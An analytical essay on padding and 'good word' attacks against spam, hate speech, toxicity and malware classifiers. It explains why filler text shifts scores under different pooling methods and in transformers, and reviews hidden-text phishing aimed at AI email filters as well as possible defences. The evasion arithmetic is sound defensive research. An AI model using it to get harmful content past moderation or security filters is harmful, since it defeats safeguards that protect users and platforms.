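For the retraining experiment, they took lists of 1,000 words that the active attacks had found and added random words from a list to each spam until it got through. If 100 words weren't enough, they left that spam unchanged. The attack reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63 per cent with ordinary good words and by 87 per cent with the best ones. For the maximum entropy filter, the reduction was more than 99 per cent with either kind. They then padded the spam in a set of 5,000 messages in the same way, added the set to the training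 data, copied it to give it more influence, and tested the retrained filters on another 5,000 messages. The retrained filters blocked between 0.15 per cent less and 1.4 per cent more padded spam than the originals had blocked before any attack, and they did no worse on spam without padding.

As with the hate speech classifiers, retraining corrected the weights that the attack relied on. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the padding in the retraining and test messages came from the same list, and Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies by checking what worked best on test data. An attacker can search for a new list after every update. Lowd and Meek wrote "we assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words, but they didn't test this.

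They also reported only how much spam was blocked, not what happened to ordinary mail containing those words. Virus Bulletin describes a 2004 experiment at Dalhousie University that gives some evidence that this can be a problem. The spam used for training and testing contained added common words, and the filter's precision fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. Retraining on padded spam may therefore make a filter block more legitimate mail, at least when the padding consists of words that everybody uses.

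### One word, a thousand times

POPFile had a weakness that made good words much easier to find. It counted every copy of a word, whereas SpamBayes only checks whether the word occurs in a message. POPFile's approach rested on the reasonable assumption that a message mentioning "Viagra" ten times is more suspicious than one mentioning it once. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) added the word "one" 1,000 times to a real spam for cheap medicines. The spam probability POPFile gave the message fell from 0.9998 to about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹.

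POPFile treated the word "one" as only weak evidence of legitimate mail, giving it a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam. Each copy therefore multiplied the odds in favour of legitimate mail by only about 1.15, but a thousand copies multiplied them by about 10⁶². The original odds were roughly 5,800 to 1 in favour of spam, so 61 copies would have been enough to cancel them.

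Guillion and Graham-Cumming looked at the databases of several long-time POPFile users and found that between 50 and 80 per cent of the 100 most common English words, excluding those that POPFile ignored, were more strongly associated with legitimate mail than with spam. They concluded that a spammer who picked one of the 100 words and repeated it would succeed 50 to 80 per cent of the time. By comparison, users had reported that POPFile normally missed less than 1 per cent of spam.

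Correcting the mistake made things worse, because telling POPFile that the message was spam also added 1,000 to its count of "one" in spam. In a second test, the researchers sent three spams stuffed with "thanks", "next" and "end", then reclassified them as spam, as the program encourages users to do. POPFile then flagged as spam a friendly note that thanked its recipient and wished him a nice weekend.

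The attack was easy to block, for instance by limiting how many copies of a word count or by ignoring words with a probability close to 0.5. Neither fix would do much against a spammer who adds a hundred different words that each point clearly to legitimate mail. Still, a design detail can matter a lot, since SpamBayes would have counted the thousand copies that overwhelmed POPFile as a single word.

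### Hidden text in current email

In an email, unlike in a tweet, attackers can hide the padding from the reader. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003), a set of slides, already had examples of white words on a white background and of a long news report about Iraq inside a fake formatting tag, which the mail program doesn't display. Graham-Cumming advised that filters shouldn't process anything the user can't see.

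Security companies now call this text salting, and they report that it is common again. Cisco's research group, Talos, noticed an increase in the second half of 2024. In one case, invisible French sentences led Microsoft's filter to record an English phishing email as French. Talos later reported in *Too salty to handle* (2025) that hidden content was far more common in spam and phishing than in legitimate mail. Attackers also salt text without appending words, by putting invisible characters inside brand names, which changes the words that the filter reads.

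Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes a closer match to the good word attack. Since April 2026, the email security company had detected more than a million phishing emails that promised gift cards or expiring reward points. The senders had hidden random stories, conversations and project notes in the emails, full of words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book". Language models let attackers write a different story for every email at almost no cost, which makes it harder for a filter to learn the padding as a sign of spam. This makes retraining less promising as a defence, because Lowd and Meek's version relied on spammers reusing their words.

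Barracuda explains that the harmless words dilute the concentration of bad ones. The experiments of 2004 and 2005 suggest that this is at best a partial explanation, because stories about puppies help only if the filter has learned to associate such words with legitimate mail. The attackers may have understood this. *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* (2026), by Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security, another email security company, examines a fake warning about cloud storage that contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in invisible type. They think the sender copied the small print because filters had accepted the original newsletter. They call the technique indirect prompt injection, although the hidden text is ordinary text meant to make the rest of the message look harmless and gives the AI system no instructions.

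It is much less clear that any of this works. Sublime's system caught the Adidas message and a fake health insurance notice that contained a story in nearly invisible letters. Its AI analyst described the story as an attempt to evade spam filters. The system also checks links, impersonated brands and whether the sender is new, and the padding changes none of these. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott said he was seeing a few dozen unique cases in a week, and said of the tactic, "We did not see it work". Barracuda's million emails are also ones that it detected, and it doesn't say how many others got through. A company can't easily count the emails it missed, and all three companies sell protection against the attack.

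Cisco Talos showed that a little invisible text could change how GPT-4o mini, a small language model, labeled a phishing email. In one test, the label changed from "neutral" to "positive". In another test on the same email, it changed from a request for action to an attempt to schedule a meeting. A filter might use these labels as evidence, but they were not verdicts on whether the email was spam.

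Hiding the text also gives defenders something to look for. Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before the classifier reads the message, as Graham-Cumming did in 2003. Hidden elements don't prove bad intent, since legitimate newsletters use them for tracking images and alternative phone layouts. But a filter can discard them without establishing intent, and the spammer then has to put the padding where the recipient can see it.

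## Why do added words change the score?

Whether harmless words can hide a harmful one depends on how the classifier combines the evidence from each word, a step called pooling. A classifier can add the words' values, average them, take a weighted average or use only the highest, and adding the same harmless words affects these methods very differently.

An invented example shows the differences. A text has one offending word with a value of 3 and three other words with a value of 0. Positive values point to the harmful class, and the classifier flags a text if its score is at or above the threshold. An attacker then appends either neutral filler, with a value of 0 per word, or benign-indicative filler, with a value of −0.1 per word. The table shows which added word changes the verdict.

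| Method | Score before the attack | Threshold | Neutral filler | Benign-indicative filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with a constant of −1 | 2 | 0 | never | 21st word |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.25 | 9th word | 6th word |
| Weighted average (attention) | 2.94 | 1.5 | 146th word | 137th word |
| Maximum | 3 | 1.5 | never | never |

The thresholds are arbitrary, so the numbers don't rank the methods by safety. They do show which kind of filler works against which method.

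### Adding up the evidence

Naive Bayes starts with the odds that any text is harmful, based on the training data, and multiplies them by a ratio for each word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the word weights described earlier, plus a first term for the starting odds. Lowd and Meek write it for spam as:

log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legit)]

In the example, a value of 3 means the offending word is about 20 times as common in harmful texts as in harmless ones, since e³ is about 20. A filler word with a value of −0.1 is only about 10 per cent more common in harmless texts. The constant of −1 is the value the first term would have if 27 per cent of the training texts were harmful. After n filler words, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.1n. Twenty words lower it to 0, and the 21st takes it below the threshold.

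Twenty-one words that are each weak evidence for the harmless class can together cancel one word that is strong evidence for the harmful class, because naive Bayes treats words as independent evidence once the class is known. That assumption is never quite true, but it causes much larger errors here than in ordinary text. If an attacker picks 21 words from a list, they have no bearing on whether the first four words are abusive, yet the formula counts each one as further evidence that the text is harmless.

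Each neutral filler word adds 0 to the sum, so adding more doesn't change the classification. Filler weighted slightly towards the harmful class makes detection more certain, which is why adding random dictionary words backfired against Lowd and Meek's filters.

Logistic regression also adds up weights, but it learns them all together instead of calculating each one separately. This helps with words that usually occur together, because training can divide the weight between them. But a long list of small negative weights can still outweigh a large positive one. In Lowd and Meek's filters, adding words whose weights summed to −1 got half of the blocked spam through. The average negative weight was −0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy, so an attacker who knew which words had negative weights would need only about 42 words of average negative weight for the first filter and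 44 for the second.

The constant may help explain why the CNN+GRU classifiers trained on data with fewer hateful tweets lost more of their score. In naive Bayes, the shares of hateful tweets in the three datasets would make the constant about −0.8, −1.6 and −2.8, so a hateful tweet with the same words would be closer to the threshold in the last dataset than in the first. The CNN+GRU classifiers don't use this formula, but training would tend to give them a similar bias towards the more common class.

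### A neural network can begin with a sum too

It would be natural to expect a neural network to avoid this problem, since it can learn how words affect each other. But if its input is a list of ones and zeros recording which words occur, its first layer is also a sum. Each unit in that layer has a weight for every word in the vocabulary and adds up the weights of the words that are present. Equivalently, each word has its own list of weights, one for each unit, and the layer adds these lists together:

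W₁x = Σ wₛ, over every word s in the text

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) showed this with a neural network that detects Android malware from features such as the permissions an app requests. They rewrote the trained network as a program that looks up a list of weights for each feature and adds the lists. The program gave exactly the same results without retraining.

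In many networks, a unit outputs 0 whenever its total is negative, so filler can erase the evidence the unit carried. Suppose a unit gives the offending word a weight of 3 and each filler word −0.1. After 30 filler words its output is 0, the same as if the offending word had never been there, and later layers can't recover that evidence from this unit. Herzog and colleagues call this cancellation. When they added harmless code to malware, the share of cases in which malware-indicating units were active fell from 28 to 13 per cent. Filler can also work by accumulation, where units that respond to harmless features build up enough evidence to outweigh the malicious evidence, even if the malicious evidence is intact.

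Both Wikipedia classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues attacked also start by adding, because Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, designed them to take a bag of character sequences as input. They still add up their inputs, even though these are character sequences instead of words, which fits the finding that using characters gave no protection against appended words.

### Averaging

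Under a mean, the example text scores 3/4, or 0.75. Each added neutral word leaves the numerator at 3 and increases the denominator by 1, so the score after n additions is 3/(4 + n). Eight words reduce it to exactly 0.25, and a ninth lowers it to about 0.23, below the threshold.

This is dilution in the ordinary sense, and it works even with filler that would fail against a classifier that sums. For example, slightly suspicious filler with a value of +0.1 a word would make a summing classifier more confident that the text is harmful, but it gets the text past the averaging classifier at the 14th word. Adding filler moves the average towards the filler's value, so any filler with a value below the threshold will work if enough is added.

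The threshold therefore matters as much as the averaging. If it were 0 instead of 0.25, neutral filler would never change the verdict, because 3/(4 + n) is always positive. A mean is at or above a threshold t exactly when the sum of (value − t) over all the words is at least 0. In the example, the offending word adds 2.75 to this sum and each neutral word subtracts 0.25. An averaging classifier is thus equivalent to a summing classifier that first subtracts the threshold from each word's value, so when the threshold is positive, neutral filler counts toward the benign class.

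The classifier would therefore also miss a 13-word text with the same offending word and 12 neutral ones, even if the writer wasn't trying to deceive it.

Classifiers can use averaging in several ways. If a program divides each word count by the length of the text before applying logistic regression, the score is the average weight of the words plus a constant. *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking* (2019) describes how the program fastText averages a document's word vectors and applies a linear model to that average. Applying the linear model to each vector and then averaging the results would give the same score, so each word again has a single value.

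Another common way to correct for length is to divide the counts by the square root of the sum of their squares. The example text has four different words, so the divisor is 2 and the score is 1.5. If the threshold is again a third of the starting score, it takes 33 different neutral words to change the verdict, because the square root grows more slowly than the length. But repeating one neutral word six times is enough, because its count is squared. A defence against long texts can therefore leave a classifier vulnerable to repeated words.

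Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, tested some of these methods on the same kind of network, a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions. They trained classifiers on film reviews, then added random Wikipedia sentences to the test reviews. Accuracy fell sharply for mean pooling and the plain BiLSTM, but much less for maximum pooling and attention. They suggest that mean pooling does badly because it weights every position equally.

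Dilution can only be part of the explanation. Diluting positive and negative reviews equally should bring their scores closer to the middle without moving many across it. For verdicts to change, the classifier must have treated the Wikipedia sentences as positive or negative, even if they seem neutral to a person, or its threshold must not have been at the neutral point.

The plain BiLSTM failed for a different reason. It classifies a text from the states it reaches at the two ends, so it has trouble with words in the middle. When Maini and colleagues trained it on reviews with Wikipedia text on both sides, which made up two thirds of the words, its accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With the added text on only one side, its accuracy was 86 per cent. This may help explain why the LSTM in the hate speech experiments lost much more performance than the CNN+GRU trained on the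 same tweets. If it classified each tweet from its final state, as LSTMs often do, it had to retain evidence of the insult while processing up to 50 more words. The position of the filler would then matter as well as its amount, and retraining could have taught the network to retain the evidence for longer.

### Weighted averages

Attention replaces the equal weights of a mean with weights that depend on the words. The network gives each word a number called a logit, raises e to the power of that number, and divides by the total for all the words, a calculation known as softmax. If word i has value vᵢ and logit aᵢ, the score is:

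Σ vᵢ exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aᵢ)

This is a simplified version. Maini and colleagues apply the weights to vectors and classify the weighted average, but adding words has a similar effect.

In the example, the offending word has a logit of 5 and every other word has a logit of 0. Since e⁵ is about 148.4, the offending word counts as much as about 148 neutral words. The text starts with a score of 2.94, close to the offending word's own value of 3. With a threshold of 1.5, the verdict changes when the neutral words together weigh more than the offending one, which takes 149 of them. The text already contains three, so the attacker has to add 146.

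Attention therefore greatly slows dilution but doesn't stop it. Under either kind of average, the score halves once the neutral filler has as much total weight as the original text, which takes 4 words under the mean and about 151 under attention. If the text can be any length, how far an attacker can dilute the score depends on how large the logits can get.

The figure of 146 is for filler with a logit of 0. If the attacker finds a neutral word with a logit of 5, one copy is enough. The offending word then has slightly less than half the weight, and the score falls to 1.49. A word can therefore lower this classifier's score even if it is no evidence that the text is harmless.

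Work on sound recognition suggests that training can produce this kind of distraction. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) shows that when a recording doesn't contain a given sound, training moves attention towards the moments where the network gives that sound the lowest probability. In one recording with bicycle noise but no bus, the network gave several moments a high probability of a bus, but its overall prediction was "no bus" because nearly all the attention was on a moment with a low probability. This was audio rather than text, and nobody was attacking the system, but filler that attracts attention could similarly reduce a harmful sentence's effect on a text classifier's score.

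Wang and colleagues also tested weighted averages that use each part's own score to set its weight. One sets the weight to e to the power of the score. Against this method, the attacker would need to add 18 neutral words to the example text, again with a threshold of 1.5. Another uses the score itself as the weight, so words with a score of 0 have no effect, however many the attacker adds. Slightly suspicious words with a score of 0.1 do have some weight, and the 33rd such word changes the verdict. The attacker should therefore add slightly suspicious words instead of innocent ones, which would be hard to guess from the general idea of dilution.

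### Taking the maximum

A maximum uses only the highest value in the text, which is 3 in the example. Adding words with values of 0 or −0.1 leaves it at 3, and adding a word with a value above 3 raises it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on scoring the steps of a model's reasoning, points out that maximum pooling directly implements the rule that a bag is positive if at least one item in it is, which is what Gröndahl and colleagues meant by presence.

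Maximum pooling suits detection, but one reason designers also use other methods is that it makes learning harder. During training, only the highest-scoring part of each example receives a correction, so the network learns nothing from the other parts. Wang and colleagues compared pooling methods on recordings of vehicles and warning sounds, where the task was to say which sounds occurred. Although this task is about presence, average pooling reached an F1 of 50.0 per cent and maximum pooling reached 45.3. With a different network trained on a much larger set of two million recordings, the gap was only about one point.

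Filler can lower the final score even if the network takes a maximum at some internal step. *Hate Speech Detection: A Solved Problem?* (Zhang and Luo, 2018) describes a CNN+GRU design that, near the end, takes the highest value of each of 100 learned features across the whole tweet. Appending common words still lowered the F1 of one classifier with this design almost to zero.

This network takes the maximum of each feature, not of a hatefulness score. Some features may respond to signs of harmless text, and a final layer weighs all the features against each other. Suppose that layer subtracts the highest "harmless" value in a text from the highest "hateful" one. The example text scores 3 − 0 = 3. Adding one filler word with a harmless value of 2 lowers the score to 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5. Adding a hundred filler words with a harmless value of 0.1 lowers it only to 2.9, the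 same as adding one of them.

To isolate this weakness, Herzog and colleagues switched their malware detector to maximum pooling but left the final layer free to count features as evidence of harmlessness. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could still disguise 99.5 per cent of the malware it had detected. The hate speech detector in *Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter* (2018) passes both the maximum and the average of its word vectors to the next layer, so filler can still affect the verdict through the average.

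### What "prevalence" can mean

In Gröndahl and colleagues' explanation, "prevalence" could mean the share of words that point to a class, the total weight of those words, or the average weight of all the words in the text. Filler often changes all three at once, so they are easy to confuse, but they lead to different predictions.

A classifier's score is proportional to the share of offending words only if the classifier gives every offending word the same value, gives every other word 0, and averages the values. None of the classifiers in the worked example requires a majority of the words to be offending, since they all flag the original text, in which three of the four words are neutral.

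Gröndahl and colleagues tested whether Google's Perspective confuses swearing with hate by adding a common swear word to "I love you". The toxicity score rose from 0.02 to 0.77. This is some evidence that Perspective does not go by the majority of words, because three of the four were still harmless, including "love", which they later used as a sign of harmless text.

Inserting the swear word into other short sentences, sometimes in place of another word, also raised their scores. "You are great" went from 0.03 to 0.82, "I am so tired" from 0.06 to 0.85 and "Food is amazing" from 0.02 to 0.68. Each of these sentences, like "I love you", then had four words, one of them the swear word. A classifier that only measured the share of offending words would have given all four sentences the same score. Perspective's scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, so the other words affected the score too.

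These examples show that one heavily weighted word can outweigh several lightly weighted ones, but they don't show how Perspective combines words. A sum, a maximum, or a mean with a low threshold could each produce high scores here.

The Wikipedia classifiers failed even though the added words were often a minority of the comment. The attack added 10 to 50 words to comments with a median length of 42 words and a mean of 84. If every number in that range was equally likely, a 42-word comment had about a 78 per cent chance of being longer than the text added to it. In a comment of 50 words or more, the added words could never be a majority.

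Judging roughly from the spread of lengths in the dataset, the filler would have outnumbered the original words in about a third of cases. But by the earlier estimate, the regression missed nearly half of the attacks it had previously caught. Even if it missed every comment that was mostly filler, it must also have missed some that were not.

The estimate is rough because the lengths are for the whole dataset, and personal attacks may be shorter than other comments. These classifiers also count characters, and the filler probably made up a larger share of the characters than of the words because it excluded short words such as "the". I wouldn't rely on the exact fractions, but they fit a summing classifier, where it doesn't matter which side has more words.

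Wulczyn and colleagues, by contrast, asked the people labelling the comments about presence: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" The classifiers learned from these presence-based labels but predicted them by adding up evidence.

The 2018 experiments didn't separate total weight from average weight, so it is harder to tell which one a classifier uses. One test would be to append the same 30 words to short and long texts that start with the same score. If the classifier sums the weights, the score falls by the same amount in both, but if it averages them, the score changes less in the long text. Another test would be to append slightly suspicious filler, which raises a sum but can lower an average. The spam filters' reaction to dictionary words fits a sum, and fastText averages by design, so the answer differs between classifiers.

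The two readings are more similar than they look, though, because comparing the average word value with a threshold gives the same verdict as subtracting the threshold from each word's value and checking whether the sum is positive. The same holds for attention, except that each difference is multiplied by the word's attention weight before summing. In this sense, a majority of weight rather than of words decides the verdict in all of these classifiers, and training determines how much weight each word has. One swear word can outweigh "I love you", and 21 dull words can outweigh one insult. If a classifier instead takes the maximum over word scores, its verdict depends only on the highest-scoring word.

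## Can every text classifier be forced to change its verdict?

Gröndahl and colleagues' second claim is that enough added material can force "any text classification system" to a given verdict. As worded, the claim is false, though it holds for some common designs. For others, whether it holds depends on details that are easy to check.

The claim is that for every classifier and every text it flags, some addition removes the flag. The addition can be of any length, because the claim is about what is possible in principle. One classifier with one flagged text that no addition can clear is therefore enough to refute it.

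### A simple counterexample

Take a filter with a list of forbidden words that flags any text containing at least one of them. If "scam" is on the list and a message contains "scam", the message still contains it after an attacker has added a million other words, and the filter still flags it. (The addition has to start with a space. Otherwise the attacker could turn a final "scam" into "scampi".)

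Later in the same paper, Gröndahl and colleagues write that keyword-based approaches "are not vulnerable to the class asymmetry problem", and they suggest bringing such methods back. They also concede that keyword lists used alone detect hate speech less well than classifiers that use short sequences of words or characters. A keyword filter still refutes the claim that every text classifier can be forced to change its verdict, because that claim is not restricted to good classifiers.

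A keyword filter assigns every text to one of two classes, so it counts as a classifier and remains a counterexample to the claim. One could exclude it by using the distinction that the claim's proponents draw between detection and classification, and limiting "classification" to systems that weigh evidence for one class against evidence for another. That would make the claim close to a tautology, but it would still be false, because some of these systems have only a limited amount of harmless evidence for an attacker to add.

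### The exact condition

A text is an extension of another if an attacker can produce the first by adding words to the second. A classifier resists all additions if and only if it flags every extension of every text it flags.

The proof has two cases. If the classifier flags every extension of every flagged text, adding words can't remove a flag. Otherwise, it accepts some extension of a flagged text, and that extension is a successful attack.

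This is hardly more than a definition, but it makes clear that only verdicts matter. The score may fall by any amount, provided it never crosses the threshold. It also shows that a classifier can fall well short of full resistance and still be an exception to the universal claim. For example, a platform might combine a keyword list with a classifier that adds up word weights, and flag any text that either of them flags. Adding words cannot clear a text that contains a listed word, but other flagged texts may remain easy to clear.

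Whether a classifier meets the condition depends on where the attacker may add words. A filter that looks for the phrase "free money" resists anything appended at the end, but inserting "holiday" between the two words defeats it. A filter that checks only the first word of a message also resists appending, but adding a single word in front defeats it. A classifier that resists insertion anywhere also resists appending, since appending is insertion at the end, but the reverse doesn't follow.

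Resistance to insertion is a very strict requirement. Higman's lemma, a 1952 result in combinatorics, implies that with a finite vocabulary, any classifier that meets this requirement is equivalent to a finite list of word sequences. The classifier flags a text exactly when the text contains all the words of some listed sequence in order, with or without other words between them. So even a large neural network, if it is insertion-proof, gives the same verdicts as an elaborate keyword filter, although the list might be far too long for anyone to write down.

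### Robust and monotone detectors

Malware researchers arrived at the same condition, because adding harmless material to a malicious program is often easier than removing anything from it. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) call a detector robust if no sequence of changes from a permitted set can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. If the only permitted change is adding words, this is the condition above.

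Their first result gives a way to satisfy it. If an attacker's changes can never lower a feature, and the score for the harmful class never falls when a feature rises, then an attack can't lower that score or change a harmful verdict to a harmless one. A classifier is called monotone if adding material can never lower its score for the harmful class. Word counts are suitable features because adding words can't reduce them, but proportions are unsuitable because adding other words can reduce them. Gimenez and colleagues warn against histograms for this reason, since an attacker can lower one byte's share of a program's readable strings by adding strings made of other bytes.

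Attackers can still evade a monotone classifier if they can lower the values of its features. In their experiments, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. A monotone network using 40 features, chosen because attackers would find them hard to reduce, withstood every attack. The same kind of network using EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes histograms, withstood them for only 71.5 per cent of the programs. An ordinary network with the 40 chosen features also withstood every attack, but it has no proof behind it, so another attack might still succeed.

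The second result, a converse, is that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one if its features are first transformed in the right way. The proof has a gap because it relies on a robust detector's score never falling, whereas the definition only rules out a change of verdict. For example, a keyword filter with a threshold of 0.5 might score a text containing a listed word 0.9 if it is short and 0.7 if it is long. Padding the short text would lower its score without changing the verdict, so the filter is robust even though its score can fall.

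We can close the gap by using the verdict in place of the score, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign", since that number never falls for a robust detector. The transformed feature is then the old detector's answer, so the result guarantees that a monotone version exists but doesn't help anyone find a good one. Still, a designer who insists on a monotone system isn't giving up any robust detector that another approach could have produced.

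### Where the claim does hold

If a classifier adds or averages fixed word values, simple arithmetic shows whether an attacker can change its verdict by appending words. The table assumes that each classifier flags at least one text and ignores words it doesn't know.

| Classifier | Most that added text can do | Can an attacker clear every flagged text? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over word counts | Lower the score without limit | Yes, if any word has a negative weight |
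| Sum over yes-or-no word features | Lower the score by the total of the negative weights | Only if the classifier accepts a text containing every word it knows |
| Average of word values | Bring the score as close as desired to the filler's own | Yes, if the classifier accepts any text at all |
| Reads the first L words, text added at the end | Fill the rest of the window | Not if some flagged text fills the window |
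| Reads the first L words, text added in front | Push the original out of the window | Yes, if the classifier accepts any text of L words |

If a classifier counts repeated words, an attacker needs only one word with a negative weight, because they can repeat it. In the earlier example of a summing classifier, 21 copies of a word with a weight of −0.1 would clear the text. If the weight were −0.001, 2,001 copies would be needed. The attack on POPFile with the word "one" worked this way.

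An attack that works in principle can still be impractical. Many systems reduce the effect of repetition by using 1 plus the logarithm of a word's count. The score still has no lower limit, so the universal claim holds, but clearing the same text with copies of the −0.1 word would now take about 178 million of them. An attacker would do better to find 21 different words. Limiting the length of a message may be enough to protect a platform from such an attack.

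With yes-or-no features, repeating a word changes nothing, so an attacker eventually runs out of harmless words to add. Suppose only 20 words in the vocabulary have negative weights, each −0.1, and a flagged text scores exactly 2 above the threshold. Adding all 20 lowers the score only to the threshold, so the text stays flagged no matter what else is appended, even though the classifier weighs evidence for both classes.

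The test in the table works for any classifier with yes-or-no word features, including a neural network. Appending the whole vocabulary gives every text the same features. If the classifier accepts those features, an attacker can get any flagged text accepted this way. If it flags them, no addition can clear a text that already contains the whole vocabulary.

In practice the limit gives very little protection, because real vocabularies contain far more harmless words than the few dozen that were enough to defeat Lowd and Meek's filters.

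A classifier that averages over words comes closest to what Gröndahl and colleagues described. Appending any text that the classifier accepts will change its verdict if the attacker repeats the text enough times. The same is true of a classifier that takes a single weighted average in which each word has a fixed attention weight.

### Text beyond the reading window

Many neural classifiers process only a limited amount of text. BERT, for example, accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a system cuts off everything past the limit, appended words can affect the verdict only if they fall within it, so appending can't change the verdict on a message that already reaches the limit.

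A short window can therefore protect a text against dilution. In the earlier example of an averaging classifier, a four-word text with one offending word stayed flagged until the attacker had added nine neutral words. If the classifier read only the first 12 words, it would never see the ninth, so adding neutral words at the end could not clear the text. Words that point to the harmless class could still clear it, because six were enough and all six would fit in the window.

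If the filler comes first instead and fills the window, the classifier reads none of the original message and judges only the filler. This works however the classifier combines its evidence, so even a keyword filter fails if it stops reading after 512 tokens. A classifier that keeps only the end of a text is vulnerable in the same way to words appended at the end.

### Attention in long texts

Most current text classifiers are transformers, like large language models. A transformer contains many attention steps, called heads, arranged in layers. Each head computes a weighted average like the one described earlier, but the logits that set the weights depend on context, so the argument about fixed weights doesn't apply directly.

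Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that every such head must nevertheless spread its attention ever more thinly as the input grows. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest logits, and n the number of tokens. Under softmax, even the token with the highest logit can't have a weight above

e^δ / n

If δ stays below some fixed number, every weight must shrink towards zero as n increases. The finite vocabulary keeps δ bounded. With finitely many possible input vectors, a model starts from a bounded region. Its layers are continuous functions, and averaging can't produce values outside the range of its inputs, so the logits stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text.

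How soon this matters depends heavily on δ, because it is in the exponent. When Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.7 across heads in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. At 5.7, a token with the highest logit loses half the weight once about 300 tokens with the lowest logit join it. The largest δ was 14.8 in the smaller model, which would take about 2.6 million such tokens, and 32.7 in the larger, which would take more than 160 trillion. Some heads could therefore keep their weight concentrated over any text anyone is likely to send, at least if all the competing tokens have low logits.

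They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6 per cent with 16 items, 81.3 per cent with 256, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384, barely better than guessing. Dispersion is unlikely to be the only cause. The items' values were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the two largest get closer together as the set grows, which makes the task harder.

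### When a smaller share changes the verdict

A harmful word can lose almost all its attention without the score crossing the threshold, so the theorem does not prove that every transformer classifier can be forced to change its verdict.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, had already proved that replacing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output of a transformer with softmax attention by at most a constant divided by n. Replacing an insult in a long text with a neutral word must therefore leave the score almost unchanged, but the verdict can still change if the threshold lies between the two scores.

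Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer for which this is true at every length. It reads a string of zeros and ones and has to accept the string if the first digit is 1. One head gives the first position a logit of c and all others a logit of 0. The other positions contribute exactly nothing to the score, which for a string starting with 1 is

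½ × e^c / (e^c + n − 1)

For a string starting with 0, the score is the same number with a minus sign, and the threshold is 0. With c = 5, the network gives strings starting with 1 a probability of about 0.516 at 1,000 digits and about 0.50002 at a million. The margin almost vanishes, but both verdicts are correct. On a real computer the score would eventually round to zero, but only for far longer strings.

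Chiang and Cholak then changed one detail, so that every 1 in the string contributes +½ and every 0 contributes −½. The first digit still has by far the largest weight, but the others now count as evidence too. With c = 5, the network accepts a 1 followed by 147 zeros, but appending one more zero changes the verdict, which makes this a small example of a successful appending attack. The attention on the first digit shrinks in much the same way in both networks, but only the second fails, because its filler counts as evidence for the other class.

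The second network is probably more like a real one. Chiang and Cholak point out that training is unlikely to make the contribution of irrelevant positions exactly zero. They trained small transformers on this task with 10-digit strings, and accuracy on 1,000-digit strings was hardly better than guessing. Dispersion is therefore a good reason to expect long padding to change verdicts, but whether it does depends on what the padding contributes.

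Veličković and colleagues prove that errors must occur in one restricted case. Their classifier has a single head and, like any computer, finite precision. They compare one important item among n − 1 copies of an unimportant one with a set containing only the unimportant one. Once the important item's weight is too small for the computer to register, the classifier can't distinguish the two inputs and gives both the same verdict, so it must be wrong about one of them. The proof excludes ties, so it doesn't apply to the first of Chiang and Cholak's networks. It also doesn't show which error the classifier makes. A detector could flag both inputs, raising a false alarm on the harmless one. For transformers with many layers, Veličković and colleagues only sketch the argument.

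Appending words can't force every transformer-based classifier to change its verdict. In GPT-style models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so appended words can't change what the model computes for the original tokens. Classifiers built on these models usually take their verdict from the last token, where dispersion applies. If a classifier instead scored every token for harm and used the highest score, appended words couldn't change its verdict from harmful to harmless, though words inserted before the harmful part still could.

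### Keeping attention focused

The theorem assumes that the logits stay bounded. Chiang and Cholak remove this bound by multiplying the logits by the logarithm of the input's length. In their second network, with c = 1, the first digit then keeps slightly more than half of the attention at any length, and the verdict is always right. Small transformers trained with this change learned the task perfectly, even from strings of 10 digits. The change also helped a machine translation model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens to translate longer ones. Its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 11.4 to 12.4.

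How well the remedy works depends on how far the important token's logit is above the others. If the gap is g and the text has n tokens, the important token's share of attention after scaling is roughly 1 / (1 + n^(1−g)). With a million tokens, that share is 99.9 per cent if the gap is 1.5, but only 0.1 per cent if the gap is 0.5. If an attacker finds filler with a higher logit than the harmful word, scaling makes matters worse by widening the filler's lead.

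Researchers have proposed several scaling rules, some growing more slowly than the logarithm and some faster. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) explains that the proposals disagree because the right rule depends on how many competing tokens have logits close to the maximum. If the scaling grows too slowly, as *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) describes, the model averages over more and more tokens, and if it grows too fast, attention collapses onto a single token. A designer can look for a rule that works well on typical long documents, but an attacker who chooses the filler also chooses how many tokens compete near the maximum, so no fixed rule can suit every attack.

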